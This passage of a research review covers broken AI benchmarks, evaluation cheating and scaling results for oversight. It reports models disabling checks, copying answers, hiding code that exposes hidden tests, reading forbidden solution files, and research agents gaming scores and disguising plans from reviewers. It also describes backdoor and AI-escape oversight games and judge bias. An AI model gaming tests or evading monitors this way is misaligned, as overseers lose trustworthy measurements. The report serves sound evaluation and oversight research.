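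- AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times over, and a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
- Five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they looked at the AI analysis. They counted 249 (34.1%).

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher. The maintainers later fixed or retired 480 tasks, nearly twice the engineers' count, although some of those faults may have been minor.

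The two reviews differed most over lenient tests, which let exploits through. Lenient tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agents' review. If the engineers were right, AI help was least reliable on the fault that matters most for reward hacking.

The best model also passed some of the broken tasks, so they didn't only lower its score. Its score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones (at least 56 by the agents' count). Some of those passes could be incomplete solutions that lenient tests let through. In others, the model may have guessed what an unfair test required or remembered it from training.

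Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Rewriting bad tests wouldn't stop this exploit.

### FrontierMath

Even mathematics benchmarks contain errors, though many of their problems have a single exact answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A program compares the model's answer with a stored one, but people can get the stored answer wrong. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, yet when Epoch had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting.

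A later AI-assisted review found far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. Epoch released a corrected set a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch changed 135 problems and removed 12, and it put the share of problems with errors at 42%, about eight times what the second human review had suggested. The first problems date from November 2024, so some of the errors had probably gone unnoticed for about a year and a half.

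Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". All the models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed much the same. The uncorrected FrontierMath was therefore still useful for comparing models, though it understated how good they all were at mathematics. The repair also came late, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part, on the day Epoch released the new version. That left little room to measure further progress.

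Epoch AI has a partial safeguard against models having seen FrontierMath answers in training. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to some of the problems. In the first version, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A much better score on the 28 than on the 20 would be a warning sign that a model had seen the answers.

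Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a case that is harder to classify. The model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work on a Tier 4 problem. Epoch allows models to look up papers, so the model broke no rule, but its answer was weaker evidence of its mathematical ability than the author had planned.

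### Cheating during the test

CAISI judges cheating by the evaluator's intent and divides it into two types. In *solution contamination*, the model obtains the answer during the test. ("Contamination" usually means that the model saw the answer in training.) In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

CAISI searched the records of its own past evaluations for models that had looked up answers or bypassed the intended task. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the model must find a secret string, GPT-5 and o3 found published walkthroughs online and copied the string. On CVE-Bench, where the model must exploit a particular security flaw, one task was to use the flaw to make a server stop responding, but GPT-4o flooded the server with random data instead. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail,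 but it disabled the check.

Successful cheating was rare, accounting for at least 4.8% of the records on CVE-Bench, 0.3% on Cybench and about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, tests that reject correct work therefore probably distorted scores much more than cheating did. But the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI confirmed only the cases that its AI reviewers had flagged.

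CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret string in Cybench, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the designers had already closed that loophole by having the scoring program restore the original tests before running them.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models reviewed each record and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI also gave them the intended solution, just as Rajan's test writers worked best when somebody already knew the right answer.

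CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the repairs. Models now take coding tests without internet access. For CVE-Bench, CAISI added a rule that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. It also relaxed a rule against looking up any further information, which was too strict because a human security researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it.

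CAISI was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' published records that they were running it offline. Earlier, when SWE-bench's users discovered that models could find later fixes in a project's history, published records let them check old submissions to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

### One model with three scores

By June 2026, cheating could make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted source code containing the expected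 answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last values differ by a factor of about 24. Counting every exploit as a failure makes sense for measuring whether the model did the task, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting exploits as successes credits the model for work it didn't do. Excluding them is a compromise, but it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

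METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Two months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

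METR also cautions that less visible cheating in a future model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see.

### Planting loopholes on purpose

Evaluators can plant exploits themselves instead of trying to recognize every one a model might find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts text games inside a simulated file system with hidden loopholes, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code. A program records when a model uses one, so no judge has to interpret the model's behaviour. Twelve models used a planted loophole in 17.2% of runs on average, and most did so more often as the games got harder. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row, those that cheated once almost always cheated again.

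Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and installed software that logs any access to those files. They then tested five current models with five levels of warning.

With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% when the instructions said that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that the model should avoid it, and to zero when they told the model not to open solutions or tests. But the general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and that model still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks after an explicit instruction not to read that folder. Under the same instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one task that it was forbidden to read the files but not to run them.

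The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a designer can always ask a model not to cheat but can't describe a loophole nobody has found. It is also easier to interpret than the runs without a warning. According to the paper, a note in the folder tells models to keep out, but the note it reproduces only explains what the files are for. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its report and offered to redo the task without them, which is hardly the same as hiding an exploit in a submission.

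The method detects only the planted loopholes, so it counts a model that games the tests in some other way as honest. The software also flags a model that opens a file by accident and doesn't use it. The rates are therefore not strictly a lower bound on reward hacking, although Roth and colleagues describe them as one.

A low cheating rate on one kind of loophole is also weak evidence of a low rate on others. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, four of the five models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark, the same four cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated the least on ImpossibleBench.

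### What gets noticed, and when

The record supports the optimists on one important point. Stronger models exposed errors that several rounds of human review had missed, and Epoch released a corrected set about a month after announcing the problem. OpenAI also thinks benchmark flaws are much easier to find now than they were a short time ago. Shah predicted something like this when he argued that better AI would also make people better at checking it.

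But designers were slow to start looking for problems. Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI gave it up, and the best score on Pro more than tripled before OpenAI audited the tests. Part of the delay came after somebody had noticed the problems. The critic's warning about Pro was public within a day, and a second person audited the whole set, reported the problems to its maintainers, and says they never replied.

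OpenAI began to doubt SWE-bench Verified when strong models kept failing the same problems. A developer has much more reason to investigate a test that seems to reject its model's good work than one that its model passes. Overly strict tests are therefore likely to be discovered sooner than exploits, which raise the score.

These benchmarks are also some of the most closely watched tests in the field. Thousands of people can read a public coding task, and rival companies gain from pointing out its faults. The tasks that developers use privately for training usually have no outside readers, and there may be far more of them. A developer can change a private task overnight, without asking anyone or making old scores useless for comparison, so it may well repair known faults faster. It also sees every attempt its model makes, but if it doesn't check the successful ones, nobody else can.

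## Measurements of how oversight changes as both sides grow stronger

On public benchmarks, models and the tools for auditing them improve at the same time, so it is hard to tell which side is gaining. Some researchers have varied the strength of one side, or of each side in turn, and measured the effect.

### Two experiments from 2022

In their 2022 paper *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately flawed reward functions and varied how capable the agents were. They changed network size, training length, how finely the agent could control its actions and how clearly it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some tasks the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain level of capability. On the simulated motorway, where the reward was average speed, a car with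 a small network joined the traffic while one with a larger network blocked the on-ramp, so a designer who had tested only small networks would have missed the problem.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varied the size of the reward model used as the metric. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the true reward.

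They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The results depend on a distance d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original's. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The true reward, starting from zero, was:

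- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The α term describes how much early optimization improves the answers. The improvement is smaller than the reward model predicts because some of the selection favors noise in the scores rather than better answers. The β term describes how quickly the benefit declines as the answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

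Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling. The true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and then declines while the reward model's score keeps rising. Lowering β by a fifth raises the peak to about 1.56. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

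Larger reward models had a lower β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Each tenfold increase in reward model size helped by about the same amount. A larger optimizer did surprisingly little harm, since the gap between predicted and true reward was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is more encouraging than Pan's result, but it is based on only two sizes.

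The paper also calculates what repeated repair should achieve. If a designer retrains the reward model on fresh judgements so that the optimization falls into k equal stages, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

For a given distance d, going from 10 stages to 20 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2. But if the designer retrains at regular distances, so that the number of stages k grows in proportion to d, the true reward keeps rising linearly. Retraining then keeps up with optimization, as long as the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers didn't test this result, which assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining.

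### Later results on reward models

The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, optimization can raise the true reward by at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is how much answers vary in quality, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Because K is d², the limit at first rises in proportion to d, which matches the early rise seen in 2022. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't help. A rule of this form closely fitted their experiments, which used a judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

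More data therefore raises the limit slowly. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to 1,000,000 raises it by about 38%. But K also grows slowly under best-of-n sampling, since it is roughly log n − 1. For the data to support the optimization, the designer has to collect comparisons roughly in proportion to the number of answers the optimizer tries. This is feasible if another model makes the comparisons but much harder if people do, because having a language model write an answer costs far less than paying a person to judge it.

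Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training against a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. They trained language models of various sizes to judge stories, then used these judges to train story writers. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the better writers. In one case, training had raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer trained with the improved judge got better at first, then declined until it was rated below a writer trained with the original judge.

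The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The final ratings came from another model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories and may be less reliable on stories written to score well with a judge. Even so, the result is a reason for designers to test a patched metric on more than a fixed set of examples.

Larger judges produced better writers in this study, though less consistently when the judges reasoned first. But larger models are not always better judges. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of good and reward-hacking answers. On average, each model rated the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 3 billion in most categories. Unlike the models in the 2022 experiment, these came from different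 developers and differed in more than size.

### Do stronger optimizers exploit more?

Several recent experiments seem to contradict Pan's finding. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all coding models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on hidden tests, so the gap between the two scores was smaller for them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models under both reward designs it compared, although the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the better design.

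These results may only mean that a stronger model has less need to cheat on a given task. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking among models that solved more of its problems, but couldn't rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as games became harder, which would fit this explanation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began during training at about the point where the true reward stopped rising or started to fall. If models tend to cheat when they can no longer improve honestly, each new generation will cheat less on a fixed benchmark, even if cheating on the hardest tasks is as common as ever.

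The model also has to be able to carry out the exploit. The models in *Countdown-Code* cheated less on a harder set of programming problems, where cheating successfully was also harder. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* predicts that the rate of difficult exploits will jump once models become able to perform them. Pan's motorway experiment shows such a jump in a simple setting. Crude exploits could therefore become less common while difficult ones suddenly become more common.

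### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the skill of an active overseer and the skill of its opponent together across many models, which none of the experiments above did. It used four games in which an overseer (the "Guard") tries to stop another model (the "Houdini") from evading its oversight.

They measured skill with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. If the overseer's rating is G and the overseen model's rating is H, the overseer wins with probability

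1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time. One 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Each model has two ratings in each game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, because it may be much better at one than at the other. Engels and colleagues had the models play both roles against one another and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. They then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots based on which answers people prefer.

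The researchers expected the curve relating a model's general capability to its skill at a game to have three parts. A model that is too weak to play gains nothing from small improvements, so the curve starts flat. It then rises in a straight line as the model becomes more capable, and flattens again once the model plays as well as anyone can. A counting game shows the whole curve. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning method is to bring the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 whenever possible. A model that has worked this out can't improve, however capable it becomes.

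The slope of the middle part is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general capability. Suppose both sides start level, and the overseer gains 0.8 points for each point of general capability while the overseen model gains 1. After both have gained 1,000 points of general capability, the overseer is 200 points behind in the game and wins about 24% of the time. After 2,000 points, it wins about 9% of the time.

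A head start only delays this. If the overseer begins 200 points ahead, the two sides are level after 1,000 points, and the overseer's win rate falls to 24% after 2,000. Using an older model as overseer creates a fixed disadvantage, unlike a lower slope, which puts the overseer further behind with every upgrade. If both slopes are 1 and the overseer is always 100 points less capable than its opponent, it wins about 36% of the time at every level.

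The slopes therefore make the dispute between Christiano and Shah measurable. Shah argued that progress in AI also improves people's ability to check it. This is true whenever the overseer's slope is above zero, but the overseer can keep pace indefinitely only if its slope is at least as steep as its opponent's.

### Results from four games

| Game | What the overseer does | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Overseen model's rating |
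|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer in a group | Rises faster | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden fault in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stops an AI system from escaping a company | Rises | Mostly flat |

In three of the four games, greater capability helped the overseer more than the side being overseen. In Debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, so a more persuasive liar faces a more persuasive opponent. This probably explains why the debaters' rating stays flat. On one of the four question sets, though, the judge's rating hardly rose either.

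Backdoor Code is the closest of the games to a coding task with a verifier. To win, the overseen model must insert a fault that a particular input will trigger, without breaking the program's original tests or being caught by the overseer. Stronger models won more often because more of their faults worked. When Engels and colleagues counted only working faults, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. The steep slope therefore reflects the ability to write working code, and it might flatten once nearly every fault works. It could stay steep if later models learn to hide faults better.

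The win condition in this game also makes the overseer look better than it is, because an overseer that flagged every program as suspicious would never lose. As in the verifier-hardening experiments, a low attack rate means little unless honest work still passes.

In Wargames, a third model narrates events over five simulated months and decides at the end whether the AI system escaped. The overseen models mostly used similar strategies, and Engels and colleagues think this may be why the stronger ones didn't win more often. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, so win rates could also have stayed flat because its verdicts didn't favor better plans.

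### Nested oversight

In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, so no overseer has to face a much stronger model directly. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, both slopes are 1, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

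| Steps | Overseer's rating minus opponent's, at each step | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | +300 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer to win, but they add more games that it could lose. Four steps are best here. Without the 400-point advantage, splitting the task in two would lower the chance of success from 1.0% to 0.8%. According to Engels and colleagues, extra steps generally help when the game favours the overseer at equal capability, and the best number of steps grows with the total distance. When the game favours the overseen model, a single step is best.

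They applied this method to the lines they had fitted to the four games. With a first overseer 400 points less capable than the final model, and the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates:

- 51.7% for Debate
- 13.5% for Mafia
- 10.0% for Backdoor Code
- 9.4% for Wargames

The rates fall further when the models being overseen are stronger. The figure for Debate also overstates the overseer's success, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

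Wargames has the lowest success rate, even though its slopes favour the overseer, because the overseen model starts well ahead. A slope shows whether oversight improves as both sides do, but the chance of success today also depends on where each side starts. A designer could therefore be catching up and still lose nearly every game for years.

The 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the 14 models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025). The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without flattening. They also assume that the steps are independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses may affect how well the next overseer works.

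### How far the games apply to metric design

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these measurements with 2026 models, so the slopes describe models that are now far behind the strongest. The abrupt changes Pan reported are a reason not to extrapolate very far from them. People's votes on chatbots are also an imperfect measure of capability, since they partly reflect taste.

The games differ from metric design in that their players follow instructions to deceive and their attackers don't learn from one game to the next. A model in training does learn, so even an overseer with a high win rate may let through enough exploits for the model to learn to use them.

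Designers, unlike the players, can also change the rules. For example, Zeng and colleagues' separate sandbox for grading was worth about 290 Elo points against an attacker without hints, even though the overseer itself did not improve. It was worth much less against an attacker that could read the verifier. Engels and colleagues similarly recommend looking for forms of oversight that give the overseer a good starting position and a steeper slope.

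A more generally capable model may not be a better overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors. Their accuracy was 30 to 49 percentage points below the best achievable, and more capable models were not detectably closer to it, though a sample of nine would reveal only a large effect. The task was easy, since a 20-line program achieved the best possible result, and the models were almost perfect once someone told them what to compare. This suggests that a designer can sometimes gain more by giving precise instructions than by using a stronger model. But the designer has to know what to look for to write those instructions, and that is often the hard part with a new exploit.

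People don't improve every few months as models do, so oversight that depends on human judgement improves much more slowly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess a GPT-4 model's answers to difficult questions. Neither of two simple forms of assistance helped overall. In one of the two studies, people became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that part of its success probably came from participants who already knew facts that the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

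There is little practical experience to compare with these laboratory results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

### The cost of repair as models grow

Win rates don't show how much work a designer has to do to maintain them. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures this with a second kind of slope. Canale assumes that the effort B needed to bring a fault below a fixed rate depends on the model's size N as

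B = aN^α

This α is unrelated to the one in the reward formulas. If the budget for repairs grows in proportion to N, repairs become easier to fit within that budget when α is below 1 and harder when α is above 1.

Using public data on training text classifiers to resist attacks, Canale found that the computing power needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew with model size raised to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computing power. In a separate experiment on language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify. None of these experiments measured the resources needed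 to stop reward hacking.

The exponents favor designers, but Canale gives a mathematical reason not to trust them for much larger models. Suppose there are two kinds of fault, and repairing them takes 100N^0.5 and N^1.5 units of effort. At N = 1, the first kind takes most of the effort, and the exponent for the total is about 0.51. At N = 100, the two take equal effort and the exponent is 1. At N = 10,000, it is about 1.49. A designer who had measured only small models would expect repairs to take a shrinking share of any budget proportional to N, but they would eventually exceed it. In Canale's experiment, the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes did rise towards 1 among the larger models.

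Canale also planted a *backdoor*, a bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in models of five sizes. Repair that used the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples. General safety training, without knowledge of the trigger, failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. A designer who measured only how much training it takes to fix known faults would have concluded that this one was easy to repair.

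## Designers' tools built from the models they are meant to constrain

Designers who don't know what to look for can ask a model to search on their behalf. That model often comes from the same laboratory as the system it tests, and is sometimes another copy of that system. If training left a gap in one, it may well have left the same gap in the other.

### Agents that repair other models

Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) whether language models could help to align themselves. It announced a project in which agents worked out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

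In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, turned to repairs. Their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking itself. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating four steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then describes a new training method in writing.
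2. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the agent's code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from the agent or a larger model.
3. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and adds the result to a shared leaderboard.

Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator measured the share of the gap that the method had closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score about 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

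The agents improved all ten behaviours. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates awkward situations for another. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalize.

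For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours, taking up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The score also drops to zero after one miss, which is hard on people who get only one try. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both preserved general ability and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal distribution, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations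 better than the average. The study is stronger evidence about cost, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers paid people $150.

In these experiments, Claude repaired other developers' models. In a smaller experiment, closer to a laboratory's real situation, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The repair training used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, which covers only the ten behaviours, so the two models may differ more than their scores do.

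### How the agents gamed the score

The agents sometimes tried to game their measure. Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the study reports as its best came from cheating.

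An agent can also exploit a score without breaking any rule. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score, 48%, also refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had set a limit on such refusals beforehand because refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. The best submission within the limit scored 22%. Of the 73 submissions that failed the checks on side effects, 69 exceeded this limit.

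The check on general ability was looser. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The test samples were too small to distinguish drops of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance, so all ten passed. The first version of the paper said the winning methods preserved general capability. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says they "largely" preserved it. It also drops a claim that an objective benchmark decides whether a repair works, and refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance.

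The evaluation included most of the human and automated checks one would want on an agent's score, but Claude models still made many of the judgements. Sonnet 5 rated sections of each record for suspicious behaviour, and Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases. In the main experiments, Sonnet 4.6 ran the Petri audits, inventing the situations and judging the responses. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of cheating, the 2.4% figure excludes it. Some parts of the evaluation didn't depend on Claude's judgement, such as the benchmarks with fixed scoring rules and the file permissions that kept agents away from the unseen test data.

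### When shared blind spots matter

Tools that resemble the optimizer could overlook the same things it does, judge its work too favourably, or deliberately work against the designer.

A model that tests a metric for exploits does no harm by missing loopholes that the optimizer would also miss, in line with Zhong and colleagues' point about a hacker of the same generation. The ideal tester for this job is therefore a copy of the optimizer. Suppose a metric has 100 loopholes, and the optimizer and the tester would each find 60. If both would find the same 60, the designer can patch every loophole that the optimizer would have used. If their discoveries are independent, the optimizer will find about 24 that the tester missed, and if they overlap as little as possible, it will find 40.

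This advantage doesn't last, because the next model may find some of the remaining 40, or a model may discover them by accident during training. Somebody also has to decide which of the tester's successful attempts are exploits. If a model decides, it is acting as a judge, and overlap has the opposite effect for a judge.

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a judge works out its own answers and accepts the model's when they match. If the judge also gets 20% wrong, but independently, then at most 4% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the model, it accepts all the wrong answers, or 20% of the total. GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own attacks in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, so it could have accepted its own mistakes in this way.

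Researchers can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance, both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. More than half of each model's mistakes are then on questions the other also gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for whether two models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, but if the trend has continued, a judge from a rival laboratory is less independent than it used to be.

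The repairs in Chen's study were also very similar. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the methods against power seeking trained it to prefer one answer over another. This lack of variety didn't noticeably hurt the scores, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But if the common approach had a weakness that no benchmark detected, it would affect almost every candidate repair.

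In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about developers combining many studies to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all wrongly clear the model when it is, that chance is at least 5%. A developer who treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident, even if every study was competent and honest. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more hidden links of this kind than human research, because the same model may have written all of it. Later, if agents also invent the metrics, a flaw in one metric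 will spread to every study that optimizes it.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was mostly weaker for larger judges.

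A judge model can overrate similar models without any preference for them, because it will mark its own mistakes as correct in any answer, and similar models make those mistakes more often.

Other studies test whether models prefer their own work. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable models often showed no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes showed more. Having the judge score several qualities separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. In an exploratory test of two models, Zhang told judges whether a program was their own and found no sign that they protected their own work. Khullar and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, found that monitors were more lenient when the layout of a conversation implied that an action was their own, but not when a sentence said so.

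The evidence that models are poor at spotting their own errors is more consistent. Zhang's two judges had little ability to recognize that their own programs were wrong once those programs had passed the tests, and SocioHack's model flagged 37% of the loopholes it had found.

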